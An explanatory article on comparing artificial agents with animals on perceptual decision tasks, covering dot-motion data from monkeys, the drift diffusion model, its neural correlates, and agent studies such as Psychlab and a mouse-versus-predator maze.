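# Comparing artificial agents with animals on perceptual decision tasks

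## The dot-motion task, its two curves and the accumulation model

Perceptual decision making is the process by which a person or animal turns noisy sensory information into a choice between actions. Neuroscientists and psychologists usually study it with simple tasks in which a subject sees, hears or feels a stimulus and reports which of two kinds it was. The subject repeats this thousands of times while the experimenter varies the difficulty. Each trial yields little more than a choice and a response time, so the results are easy to compare across subjects and species. Researchers can also compare them with results from an artificial agent, meaning a system that receives stimuli and chooses actions, such as a trained neural network or a language model operating a computer. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent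 reinforcement learning*, did this with networks they had trained on a task often used with monkeys.

In the random dot motion task, the subject watches a noisy cloud of moving dots and reports the cloud's overall direction. The share of dots that carry the signal is called the coherence, and higher coherence makes the trial easier. The other dots jump to random places, so following any single dot is little help. In the reaction-time version, the subject may answer at any time, so the experimenter measures both the choice and the response time on each trial. Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen published the standard monkey data for this version in 2002. Boahen (2013), in *BioE332 Lecture 2*, reproduced their methods and data tables for a course at Stanford.

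### One trial

A rhesus monkey fixes its gaze on a spot in the centre of a monitor. Two targets appear, one on either side. After an unpredictable wait, 0.7 seconds on average, the dots appear inside a circle five degrees of visual angle across, roughly three fingers' width at arm's length. The signal dots move toward one of the two targets, and the monkey answers by moving its eyes to the target it thinks they are moving toward. The computer removes the dots as soon as the monkey's gaze leaves the central spot, so the monkey can't gather more evidence once it has begun to respond. Reaction time runs from the onset of the dots to the start of the eye movement. A correct choice earns a drink, and an error adds 0.75 seconds to the wait for the next trial.

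Direction and coherence change at random from trial to trial. The usual coherences are 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2%. At 0% there is no right answer, so the monkey gets its drink on half of those trials, whichever direction it chooses.

The screen refreshes 75 times a second. Each set of dots appears for one frame and returns three frames later, with the signal dots shifted in the direction of motion and the rest moved to random positions. The display therefore carries no motion information until the first shift, about 40 milliseconds after onset.

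Two features of the procedure shaped the reaction times. Roitman and Shadlen found the random wait essential because monkeys that could predict the onset of the dots responded faster, and their reaction times varied less with coherence. The experimenters also withheld the drink until at least 0.8 seconds after onset for one monkey and 1.2 seconds for the other, however quickly it answered. A monkey therefore had some reason to answer within about a second but none to answer faster. The published times reflect this reward timing as much as they reflect the species.

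### The two curves

A psychometric curve plots choice or accuracy against stimulus strength, and a chronometric curve plots mean reaction time against stimulus strength. The table below gives both for the two monkeys combined. The percentages come from the trial counts in the published tables, and the times are averages over the two targets, weighted by the number of trials.

| Coherence | Trials | Correct | Mean reaction time, correct trials | Mean reaction time, errors |
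|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,019 | no right answer | 826 ms (all trials) | |
| 3.2% | 1,028 | 64% | 806 ms | 845 ms |
| 6.4% | 1,025 | 78% | 758 ms | 831 ms |
| 12.8% | 1,023 | 94% | 675 ms | 830 ms |
| 25.6% | 1,026 | 99.5% | 542 ms | 736 ms (5 trials) |
| 51.2% | 1,028 | 100% | 423 ms | no errors |

Accuracy is close to its maximum by 25.6% coherence, but reaction time falls by another 120 milliseconds when coherence doubles to 51.2%. The chronometric curve therefore still provides information about the subject where the psychometric curve is nearly flat. The two monkeys performed similarly, with one needing 6.8% coherence to reach 82% correct and the other 8.0%. Being free to answer early did not make them less accurate. In separate blocks where they had to watch the dots for a full second before answering, they needed more coherence to do equally well, 9.1% and 10.9%.

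Three further quantities come up whenever people fit or compare these curves.

The lapse rate is the error rate that remains however easy the stimulus is. A subject that blinks, loses interest or presses the wrong button makes errors unrelated to seeing, so its psychometric curve levels off below 100% correct. These monkeys made no errors in 1,028 trials at the highest coherence. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy Differs Between Humans and Rats*, ran a dot-motion task with both species and found error rates above 10% on the strongest stimuli more often in rats than in humans. Some rats' accuracy was still rising as coherence reached 100%, so it is hard to tell whether their errors were lapses or the result of poor eyesight.

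Non-decision time is the part of a reaction time taken up by sensing and moving rather than deciding. Light has to become a signal in the relevant part of the brain, and a finished decision has to become a movement. Liu and Wang (2008), in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, simulated the monkey experiment with a network of model neurons and allowed about 200 milliseconds for sensing and 70 for moving. Experimenters can't observe non-decision time directly in behaviour, so they estimate it, mostly from the minimum that the chronometric curve approaches on very easy trials.

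The speed-accuracy trade-off is the accuracy a subject gains by responding more slowly. It complicates any comparison of two subjects on one curve alone, because a subject with poor vision who responds slowly can be as accurate as one with sharp vision who responds quickly.

### Adding up noisy evidence

The usual explanation of both curves is evidence accumulation, in which the subject adds up successive noisy samples until the total reaches a threshold. *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) introduces the idea with two coins in a bag, one fair and one that comes up heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it as often as they like, and then has to say which coin it is.

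Each toss should get a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's probability with the trick coin to its probability with the fair one. A head is worth log(0.6/0.5), or +0.182, and a tail log(0.4/0.5), or −0.223. The tosser keeps a running sum of the weights and stops when it reaches a threshold on either side of zero. For a 5% error rate, the thresholds are ±log 19, or about ±2.94, so seventeen heads in a row would be enough to choose the trick coin, and a mixed run would take longer. No other procedure reaches the same error rates with fewer tosses on average. Gold and Shadlen distinguish the momentary evidence, which is the weight of the current toss, from the decision variable, which is the running sum of all the weights so far.

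In the dot-motion task, each brief glimpse of the display corresponds to a toss. It adds a number to a running sum, positive if the glimpse looked rightward and negative if it looked leftward, and this number is mostly noise. If the glimpses become infinitely short and the noise is Gaussian, the sum follows a jittery path with a steady average slope. This is the drift diffusion model, the standard mathematical model of evidence accumulation between two thresholds. The threshold that the path reaches first determines the response. Strong motion makes the slope steep, so the path reaches a threshold quickly and seldom reaches the wrong one. With weak motion, the path wanders more before reaching a threshold, so responses are slower and more often wrong.

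Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, worked out what the simplest version of this model implies for the two curves. They assumed that the slope is proportional to coherence and that coherence changes nothing else. They also put the thresholds at equal distances from the starting point, which assumes no bias toward either response. The model then has three parameters: the sensitivity k, which is the slope per unit of coherence; the threshold distance A, which places the thresholds at +A and −A; and the non-decision time, a constant added to the decision time. Evidence has no natural unit, so they measured it in units of its noise, scaled so that the variance of the running sum grows by one every second.

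With coherence C written as a proportion (0.064 for 6.4%), the formulas are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2AkC))

mean decision time = (A / kC) × tanh(AkC), or A² when C = 0

mean reaction time = mean decision time + non-decision time

These formulas can be derived from the model, starting with accuracy. Suppose the running sum has reached some value x, and compare the probability of that if the dots are moving right, with slope +kC, and if they are moving left, with slope −kC. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives odds of exp(2kCx) to 1 in favour of right. The elapsed time cancels out, so the sum alone is enough to judge the direction. A decision happens when x equals A, so the odds of being correct are then exp(2AkC) to 1. Converting these odds to a probability gives the first formula.

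The mean decision time follows from an old result in statistics known as Wald's identity: on average, the height of the path when it stops equals its slope multiplied by the time it has been going. Write p for accuracy. The path stops at the correct threshold, a distance A in the right direction, on a share p of trials, and at the wrong one on the rest, so its average final height is A × (2p − 1). Dividing by the slope kC gives

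mean decision time = (A / kC) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

and tanh(AkC) in the second formula is just 2p − 1 written another way. When coherence is zero there is no slope to divide by, but the noise still spreads the paths out. The average squared height grows by one unit per second, every path stops at a squared height of A², and so the average path takes A² seconds.

### A worked example

With A = 0.8, k = 12 and a non-decision time of 0.35 seconds, a subject guessing at zero coherence takes an average of 0.8² + 0.35 = 0.99 seconds. At 6.4% coherence the slope is 12 × 0.064 = 0.77 units per second, which is less than the spread that noise alone produces in one second, so errors should be common. AkC is 0.61, accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−1.23)) = 77%, and mean reaction time is 0.57 + 0.35 = 0.92 seconds. At 25.6% the slope is four times steeper, so accuracy rises to 99% and mean reaction time drops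 to 0.61 seconds.

The threshold has the same height on all of these trials, but a choice made on reaching it is much more likely to be right when coherence is high. The odds that the choice is right are about 3.4 to 1 at 6.4% coherence and more than 130 to 1 at 25.6%.

Raising the threshold A to 1.2 while keeping the other parameters fixed shows the speed-accuracy trade-off: accuracy improves but responses slow down, mainly on hard trials. At 6.4% coherence, accuracy rises from 77% to 86% and reaction time from 0.92 to 1.49 seconds. At 51.2%, where accuracy was already practically perfect, reaction time rises by less than a tenth of a second.

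The accuracies in the first example are close to those of the monkeys, but the times are too long. Accuracy depends on A and k only through their product, so lowering A and raising k to compensate shortens the times without changing the psychometric curve. The table compares the first setting with a second one that has A = 0.7, k = 13.7 and a non-decision time of 0.34 seconds. These values were picked by hand, not fitted.

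| Coherence | Model accuracy, both settings | Monkeys' accuracy | Reaction time, first setting | Reaction time, second setting | Monkeys' reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | no right answer | 0.99 s | 0.83 s | 0.83 s |
| 3.2% | 65% | 64% | 0.97 s | 0.82 s | 0.81 s |
| 6.4% | 77% | 78% | 0.92 s | 0.78 s | 0.76 s |
| 12.8% | 92% | 94% | 0.79 s | 0.68 s | 0.67 s |
| 25.6% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.61 s | 0.54 s | 0.54 s |
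| 51.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.48 s | 0.44 s | 0.42 s |

Three numbers put all six reaction times within 20 milliseconds of the monkeys' and every accuracy within about two percentage points.

### Why the pair is a stricter test than either curve

In the accumulation model, the accuracy and reaction-time curves can't be chosen separately, although many S-shaped functions would fit the accuracies alone and many decreasing functions would fit the reaction times alone. The accuracies fix the product Ak, and the slowest and fastest reaction times fix A² and the non-decision time. That leaves no free parameters, so the model has to predict the reaction times at every coherence in between.

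The relation between decision time and accuracy can be used to check this on real data. Subtracting the non-decision time from each mean reaction time, multiplying by C and dividing by (2 × accuracy − 1) should give the same number, A/k, at every coherence. With a non-decision time of 0.34 seconds, the monkeys' data give values between 0.043 and 0.053 over a sixteenfold range of coherence. The lowest value is at 51.2% coherence, where decision time is so short that a small error in the non-decision time changes the result considerably.

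Palmer and colleagues expressed the same constraint as a single ratio. They divided the coherence at which reaction time is halfway between its slowest and fastest values by the coherence at which accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect. In the model, these coherences are about 1.92/(Ak) and 0.55/(Ak), so their ratio is close to 3.5 for any parameter values. In the worked example, they are 20% and 5.7%. Other models give different ratios, such as 1.0 for an extreme form of extrema detection in which the subject waits for one strong sample, without adding any up, and guesses if none arrives.

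They then measured the ratio in people by fitting each curve with its own sensitivity and comparing the two estimates. Six observers, two of whom were among the researchers, did the dot task with the same coherences as the monkeys and answered with eye movements. The ratio averaged 3.4, with a standard error of 0.2. Three parameters per observer described eleven data points well. The threshold A averaged 0.71, the sensitivity k about 21, and non-decision time 347 milliseconds. Sensitivity varied the most, from 9 to 28, although the observers were all healthy young adults looking at the same screen. The thresholds partly reflect instructions, since the experimenters had asked four of the six to aim for about 800 milliseconds on the hardest displays.

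In a second experiment they made such requests deliberately, asking two observers to aim for half a second, one second or two seconds on the hardest trials. If the parameters mean what their names suggest, this instruction should change the threshold, A, but not sensitivity, k, or non-decision time. The results roughly matched. A rose from just under 0.5 to about 1.3, enough to lengthen the slowest decisions about sevenfold, while k fell only from 28 to 25 and non-decision time from 313 to 296 milliseconds. In a third experiment, two observers pressed buttons instead of moving their eyes. For one, this added 81 milliseconds to non-decision time and left the other two parameters unchanged, as the model predicts. For the other, all three parameters changed.

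The fit is imperfect. With the two-second instruction, a slope that rose a little faster than in proportion to coherence clearly fit the data better. When the researchers replaced the dot task with judging which of two noisy patches was brighter, the ratio fell to between 2.7 and 3.1.

The last column of the monkey table shows a more serious failure of the model. With thresholds at equal distances from the starting point and a fixed slope for each coherence, wrong decisions should take exactly as long on average as right ones. The monkeys' errors were slower, by about 150 milliseconds at 12.8% coherence. Human errors tend to be slower too. Shevinsky and Reinagel tested rats and humans with the same trial structure, hardware and software, and found the reverse in rats, whose slower answers were more often correct. Letting the slope vary from trial to trial at a given coherence makes the model's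 errors slower than its correct decisions, and letting the starting point vary makes them faster. Each change adds a parameter, and the need for it is hard to see in a chronometric curve, which usually contains only mean reaction times for correct trials.

Success on both curves also does not single out this model. Palmer and colleagues note that an older and more general theory, in which the subject sums discrete samples from almost any distribution, yields the same chronometric curve. Their result does support the idea that, at least for observers like theirs, one process underlies both speed and accuracy.

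### Momentary and accumulated evidence in the brain

The model attracted more interest from neuroscientists because two areas of the monkey cortex seemed to resemble its parts.

The middle temporal area, MT, processes visual motion. More than 90% of its neurons respond more strongly to one direction than to the opposite one. While a monkey watches the dots, these neurons fire at a roughly constant rate that changes linearly with coherence. This is how momentary evidence should behave, and it matches Palmer and colleagues' assumption that the slope is proportional to coherence. Lesions and electrical stimulation of MT affect the monkeys' judgments, so the animals seem to use this signal.

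Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), by contrast, respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. Roitman and Shadlen recorded from 54 of these neurons, arranging the screen so that one of the two targets lay in the place that neuron responded to. About 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, firing began to rise if the monkey was going to choose that target and to fall if it was going to choose the other. The rise was steeper for stronger motion, but just before the eye movement the rates for all coherences converged at about 68 spikes per second, as if a fixed level of activity had ended the decision. Among trials of the same coherence, the rise was generally steeper when the monkey answered sooner. This pattern is much like what a running sum rising to a threshold would produce.

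Recordings of this sort provide only correlational evidence. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) passed small currents through clusters of LIP neurons while monkeys did the reaction-time task. The current shifted the monkeys' choices toward the target that those neurons represented.

The standard account came to be that MT represents the momentary evidence and LIP the running total, and Wispinski and colleagues still use it as their template for what a primate-like network should contain. The claim about LIP is less secure than the claim about MT. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* focuses on a difficulty with the usual task design. The neurons that supposedly add up the evidence also select where to look, so a rising firing rate could reflect either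 process.

One way around this is to have the monkey signal that it has decided before it can report which direction it chose. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes such an experiment, with recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys. The monkey first looked at a neutral blue target, which switched off the dots and gave the reaction time but not the chosen direction. It later reported the direction with a second eye movement to one of two red targets. Under those demands, the decision process divided into separate, coordinated patterns of activity rather than appearing as a single ramp toward a single target.

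## Why compare agents with animals, and which claim to test

Any system that can receive the display and choose between two responses can do the dot-motion task, and it will produce the same kinds of records as a monkey. Researchers have several reasons to want those records from artificial agents.

One reason to compare agents with animals is control over the task. Agents already navigate and compete in elaborate game worlds, but a high score doesn't show which abilities produced it, because most such games draw on several abilities and can be won in several ways. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) point out in *Psychlab* that psychologists long ago had the same problem with natural behaviour and responded by designing experiments that isolate one faculty at a time. Those experiments come with methods of analysis and published results, such as Roitman and Shadlen's monkey data.

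The tasks also need no language. Human volunteers usually learn what to do from instructions, but monkeys learn it from rewards. So do reinforcement-learning agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent trained from scratch on dots alone has not been exposed to descriptions of the experiment, but a language model may have been. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, warn that well-known psychological test items probably appear in the text these models learn from.

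Errors and response patterns contain information that a success rate leaves out. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), the agents' final scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of 30 cognitive tasks. Response patterns, such as a preference for one side or a habit of repeating a choice that had just been rewarded, separated agents from people even where the scores matched. Large comparisons often leave out response times. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 50 language models on 258 experiments on human reasoning but did not analyse response times. On text questions, the best model's answers shared 59% of their variance with people's average answers, while two halves of the human sample shared 93% with each other.

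Researchers can also use agents to ask why a behaviour arises. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, describe optimising a network for a task and then checking whether its behaviour or internal activity has come to resemble that of people doing the same task. If it has, the shared property may be a consequence of doing the task well. The paper reports that this approach has had success in explaining features of vision and hearing.

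Researchers can change one thing about an agent and train it again. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), which compared 52 children with 30 artificial agents on tasks adapted from animal research, makes this point about errors that agents share with animals or children. If an agent errs in the way a pigeon or a six-year-old does, researchers can reset it, give it different experience or restructure it to find out which factor matters. Rearing a new animal, by contrast, can take years. In their work on the dot task, Wispinski and colleagues varied the noise in the environment and concluded that noise was critical to the emergence of primate-like decisions.

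### Four claims and the evidence for each

"The agent decides like a monkey" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the agent performs as well as the animal. To support this, a researcher needs the same task, the same definition of success for both, and accuracy at each level of difficulty. These can be hard to get from published work. *CheeseBench* (2026) tested language models on rodent laboratory tasks simplified into grid worlds. To obtain rodent scores, it converted measures such as escape time and error count into a pass mark, then used published learning curves to estimate how often trained animals would have met that mark. *CheeseBench* describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points. They could show that a model performs far worse than rodents, but they are too rough to show that it performs equally well.

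A second possible claim is that the agent shows the same behavioural signatures, meaning patterns that the species reliably produces on the task. Testing this requires trial-by-trial choices and response times across a range of difficulties. It also requires data from several animals, since an agent may differ from one monkey no more than another monkey does. Researchers should list the signatures before looking at the agent's data, because two sets of curves will always agree on something. Ying and colleagues draw a similar distinction between human-level AI, which matches or exceeds human accuracy, and human-like AI, which has similar errors, uncertainty and variation; a system can be either one without being the other.

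A claim about strategy goes further because it specifies the rule the subject uses to turn evidence into a choice. In the dots task, the subject could accumulate evidence or wait for one strong sample, which is called extrema detection. Both strategies make accuracy rise and reaction time fall as coherence increases, so curves with that general shape can't distinguish them. The researcher has to test the agent and the animal in conditions where the two strategies would produce different behaviour.

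The strongest claim is that the agent has the same mechanism, the internal process that produces the behaviour. Suppose a language model looked at successive frames of the dots, wrote down a running tally and answered when the tally was large enough. It would share the monkey's supposed strategy of accumulation, but it might contain nothing like the neurons in LIP whose firing climbs as the evidence comes in. Evidence about mechanism has to come from inside both systems. For monkeys, this includes recordings and stimulation experiments like that of Hanks and colleagues. For networks, researchers can read out the activity of the units and then alter it. A network that does a task well may still not match the animal internally. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) reports that in a 2025 contest that scored networks on a foraging task and on how well they predicted the activity of mouse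 neurons, a simple network did best at foraging and a deeper one did best at predicting the neurons.

Ying and colleagues relate distinctions like these to the three levels that David Marr, a vision scientist, proposed for describing any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and its physical realisation. Two systems can agree at one level and differ at the others, so a stronger claim in this list doesn't always imply a weaker one, even though it needs more evidence. For example, an agent could accumulate evidence exactly as a monkey does and still perform far worse because its camera is blurred.

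### Why good performance alone can produce the curves

Any subject, animal or artificial, that gains by being right and loses by waiting has a reason to answer faster on easy trials. The accumulation model from the previous section can be used to estimate the benefit. With sensitivity k = 13.7 and thresholds at ±0.7, the setting that came close to the monkeys, a subject watches the dots for an average of 0.34 seconds over the six usual coherences. It gets 81% of trials right, counting half of the zero-coherence trials as correct. A second subject with the same sensitivity watches every display for a fixed time, then chooses the direction its total favours. It gets 77% right with 0.34 seconds per trial and needs about 0.69 seconds, twice as long, to reach 81%. Learning to stop early when the evidence is strong therefore saves time without reducing accuracy, and it also produces a falling chronometric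 curve.

Huang and Rao (2013) developed this argument more fully in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain*. Their subject has noisy observations, a set of payoffs and the aim of collecting as much reward as possible, but it doesn't start with an accumulation rule.

The observations are spikes from MT neurons that prefer either rightward or leftward motion. The probability of each kind of spike depends on the direction and coherence of the dots, which the subject doesn't know. After each spike, the subject uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the direction, for which it needs only the running counts of rightward and leftward spikes. It then answers right, answers left, or waits for another spike. A correct answer earns a reward, an error earns nothing or incurs a penalty, and each wait slightly reduces the total reward.

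Huang and Rao calculated the best policy by dynamic programming, a method that finds the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A subject following this policy waits at first, however one-sided the counts are, because a handful of spikes is unreliable. As spikes accumulate, it answers on smaller and smaller imbalances, so it is accumulating evidence to a threshold that falls over time. Modellers had sometimes added a falling threshold to the drift diffusion model only to fit the data. In Huang and Rao's model, the falling threshold follows from the payoffs, because a display that is still ambiguous after a long look probably has low coherence, and the subject does better to answer and move on to the next trial.

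The whole policy is determined by one ratio, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer divided by the penalty for one wait. By adjusting only this ratio, Huang and Rao brought the model's accuracy curve close to a monkey's. They needed two more numbers, the duration of a step and the non-decision time, to convert steps into milliseconds. The model therefore predicted the shape of the chronometric curve, which was also close to the monkey's, but not its scale. They then took data from a person who had done the task at normal speed and again under instructions to go more slowly. Changing only the ratio accounted for the shift in both curves.

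Reward maximisation alone doesn't produce these curves. The model also includes noise based on measurements of MT neurons and a penalty for time. An agent that could measure the displacement of every dot exactly would be fast and correct even at 3.2% coherence, and one with no such penalty would have little reason to stop gathering evidence. But an agent with noisy input and a penalty for time should produce curves of roughly the monkey's shape if it learns the task at all well. The absence of these curves would therefore be more informative than their presence, which mostly confirms that the agent has learned the task.

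How serious this problem is depends on the claim being tested. If a reward-maximising model responds faster to strong motion, that helps explain why monkeys do too, which is the kind of answer Kanwisher and colleagues seek. But the same result is very little evidence that the model and the monkeys share a mechanism.

Patterns that good performance doesn't require are more useful for that second purpose. The direction of the dots is random on every trial, so favouring one side or repeating the last rewarded choice brings no extra reward. Lapses on the easiest trials lose reward. If an agent reproduced a species' side preferences and lapse rate, the match would need an explanation other than competence. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models with behavioural experiments, makes this distinction in its scoring by labelling each signature as a capacity or a bias.

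The distinction has two weak points. First, an agent can match a lapse rate for trivial reasons. Many reinforcement-learning agents explore by choosing some actions at random, and if the experimenter leaves that on during testing, they will make errors on easy trials that have nothing in common with a rat's inattention. Second, whether a pattern wastes reward depends on what the subject finds rewarding. Huang and Rao note that hunger, thirst and motivation may influence an animal's payoffs, and an experimenter can't observe these directly. The monkeys' slow errors are one pattern that could move from one category to the other. They look like an imperfection when compared with a model with fixed thresholds. With a falling threshold, late decisions rest on less evidence and are more often wrong, so slow errors could be part of the best available policy.

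### An early test of an agent: Psychlab

Leibo and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built Psychlab, a psychology laboratory inside a three-dimensional video game. The agent stands on a platform facing a large simulated monitor and can turn its gaze in any direction. It starts a trial by looking at a red cross and answers by looking at a target, much as a monkey does. It earns one point for a correct trial and nothing otherwise. The difficulty adapts to performance, so an agent that is still guessing keeps getting the easiest trials. People can take the same tests with a mouse and a screen, but the human data came from a single expert observer, who was one of the researchers.

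Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, then a leading reinforcement-learning agent, which combined an image-processing network with a form of memory. Its accuracy on the dot-motion task was at chance for every coherence. It also failed to notice changes between two successive displays and to keep track of moving objects. Leibo and colleagues took these failures together as a sign that UNREAL had trouble combining information over time, despite its memory. They also raised the simpler possibility that UNREAL may have failed the dot task as much because of its training as because of its design. Monkeys learn the task in stages, first only holding their gaze, then looking at a single target, then doing so with dots present, and only then choosing by direction. UNREAL was not trained in stages like these.

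The tasks that UNREAL could do are more instructive about what a match means. In visual search, where the subject has to find a target among distracting items, UNREAL was almost perfect after training and so was the human observer, but their reaction times differed. When the target differed from the other items only in its combination of colour and orientation, the person's reaction time rose steadily with the number of items. The published literature reports the same rise, which is the best-known human signature of the task. UNREAL's reaction time stayed flat because its network processes the whole image in parallel.

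On another test, UNREAL resembled a human observer more closely than anyone had designed it to. Subjects had to detect a circular arrangement in a field of paired dots, with added noise dots making it harder. Both UNREAL and the human needed about half of the pattern to be intact, and both failed when each pair consisted of one black and one white dot, a known weakness of human vision. Competence at the task doesn't explain a shared failure like this. However, UNREAL had worse acuity than the person at the same image resolution, so the two differed at an earlier stage of processing despite their similar thresholds on the pattern task.

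Psychlab measures reaction time in game steps, and the game runs at 60 steps a second for human players. If it ran at 30, people's reaction times, counted in steps, would change, but an agent's might not. Leibo and colleagues therefore allow only qualitative comparisons of timing between people and agents.

### Mice and agents in a maze with a predator

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared animals and agents on a task closer to ordinary animal life. Eight thirsty mice, four male and four female, crossed a hexagonal arena with movable obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. The robot drove to where it had last seen the mouse and searched hidden places at random when it had lost sight of it. If the robot came within 27.5 centimetres of the mouse, it delivered an unpleasant puff of air.

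The agent's version was a simulation with the same layout and with speeds scaled to those of the real mouse and robot. The agent could detect the predator only when it was in view. It received +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for a puff. These amounts were equal in size because the researchers considered both the water and the air mild stimuli. The main agent, TD-MPC2, learns a model of its environment and plans with it.

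| Measure | Mice | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Paths that followed the walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |

On success rate alone, the agent looks similar to a mouse but slightly worse. The other rows show that it behaves differently. Mice hesitated at the entrance, kept close to walls and obstacles, and covered most of the arena, while the agent went more or less straight for the goal. Mice also avoided the robot after a single puff, whereas the agent usually needed several.

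Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of self-preservation. Given the optimality problem, though, the agent and the mice may have differed mainly in what they were maximising. If every failed run ended in one puff, the mice earned about 0.72 points per run and the agent 0.60, but the agent's runs were half as long, so it earned roughly 0.085 points per step to the mice's 0.051. Hurrying was a reasonable policy under the simulation's payoffs. A mouse probably doesn't value a drink and an encounter with a predator equally, because its ancestors seldom survived being caught.

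Han and colleagues' attempt to close the gap fits this reading. They first multiplied the penalties in the agent's stored experiences by 200, which produced more varied paths and more wall-following but no waiting. They then lowered the value of situations in which the agent's estimates for different actions varied widely, as happened when the predator came near. With both changes, the agent waited on 32.4% of runs and took 13.89 steps on average. The overlap between the places it and the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. However, the overlap score counts only whether both visited a place, not how often, and the new agent still used the centre of the arena more than mice do.

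The researchers designed these changes after studying the mice, to make the agent resemble them. The improved match shows that an exaggerated memory of danger and a dislike of uncertainty are enough to produce much of the behaviour. This suggests a hypothesis about why mice behave as they do, which could be tested on mice.

A language model, ChatGPT-4, controlled the simulated mouse in a smaller number of runs. It too entered the arena directly, but its output described it as "moving cautiously towards the goal", so that description would have been poor evidence about its strategy.

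### Two objections

Laboratory animals are an odd standard of natural behaviour, because a monkey may train for months on a display that it would never meet in the wild. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that slow forms of learning, such as habit formation, may affect a monkey's results in ways that they can't affect those of a person who takes part for an hour. They also see an advantage in this, because reinforcement-learning agents learn slowly too, so the trained monkey is a closer counterpart than the human volunteer. But the advantage is mixed, because long training for reward also brings an animal closest to the reward-maximising curves that any competent agent would show.

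Ying and colleagues criticise simplified tasks more generally. They want tests of human-like intelligence to involve ambiguity, context and several abilities at once, as real situations do. They mainly criticise question-and-answer benchmarks for reasoning and social judgment, and they concede that a task that is natural for a person may not be natural for an AI system. The maze experiment suggests that rich and simple tasks have different uses. Its richer setting revealed large differences that a two-choice task would not have shown, but it left several possible explanations, including payoffs, innate habits and the learning method. A researcher can vary one of these at a time in the dot task.

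The other objection is that animal behaviour isn't a standard of good behaviour. Some rats lapse on 10% of easy trials, and a machine doesn't need to do the same. Ying and colleagues largely agree where a task has a correct answer, and say that copying human errors there may be counterproductive. They leave open which human biases an AI system should share, since some are harmful and others help people decide with limited resources. The dot task has a correct answer at every coherence above zero, so the reason to compare agents with animals on it is scientific. Researchers can learn about an agent from how it differs from an animal, without counting the difference as a fault.

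Even a purely descriptive comparison needs an accurate description of the animal. Ying and colleagues showed how easily researchers assume they already have one. They gave items from nine AI benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers matched the official labels only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of recognising supportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They recommend collecting responses from the population being studied and keeping the full range of answers, because a single "correct" label or an average hides how much individuals differ.

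## Choosing the animal data

The monkey curves in the first section come from two highly trained rhesus monkeys that gained nothing by answering very quickly. An agent that failed to match them might still resemble a rat, a mouse or an unpaid student participant. Comparing an agent with "the animal" involves choosing a species, some individuals, a training method and, for people, a set of instructions. Each choice changes the curves the agent is supposed to match.

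### A standard task for mice

The International Brain Laboratory is a group of neuroscience laboratories that train mice on the same task, using the same equipment and procedures. The mouse faces a screen with its head held still and its front paws on a small steering wheel. Once it has kept the wheel still for about half a second, a tone sounds and a grating, a patch of light and dark stripes, appears on the left or right. Turning the wheel slides the grating sideways. If the mouse brings the grating to the centre, it gets a drop of sugar water. If it moves the grating the wrong way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait two seconds.

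Contrast, the difference in brightness between the stripes, sets the difficulty, as coherence does for dots. Training starts with contrasts of 100% and 50%, and the computer adds fainter gratings as the mouse improves. Trained mice get contrasts of 100, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 0%. At 0% no grating is visible, but the computer still assigns a correct side.

In the basic task, the grating is equally likely to appear on either side. In the full task, each session starts with 90 trials like that and then alternates between blocks of 20 to 100 trials in which the grating appears on one side 80% of the time. No signal marks the start of a block, so the mouse has to infer the favoured side from recent trials. Knowing the favoured side helps most when the grating is faint or invisible.

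*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) reports on 206 mice that began training in seven laboratories in three countries. Of these, 140 became proficient in the basic task and 98 in the full one. Learning the basic task took 18 days on average, with a range of 3 to 59. Learning speed differed between laboratories, but the trained mice behaved similarly in all of them.

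The researchers described each mouse's choices with this curve:

P(right) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × [1 + erf((c − μ)/σ)] / 2

Here c is the contrast, which is negative when the grating is on the left, and erf is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The lapse rates for left and right gratings are γ and λ. The bias μ shifts the curve sideways, and the threshold σ sets how gradual the curve is.

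| Trained mice, basic task | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on gratings of 50% or 100% contrast | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| Threshold σ, in % contrast | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| Bias μ, in % contrast | 0.3 | 8.4 |

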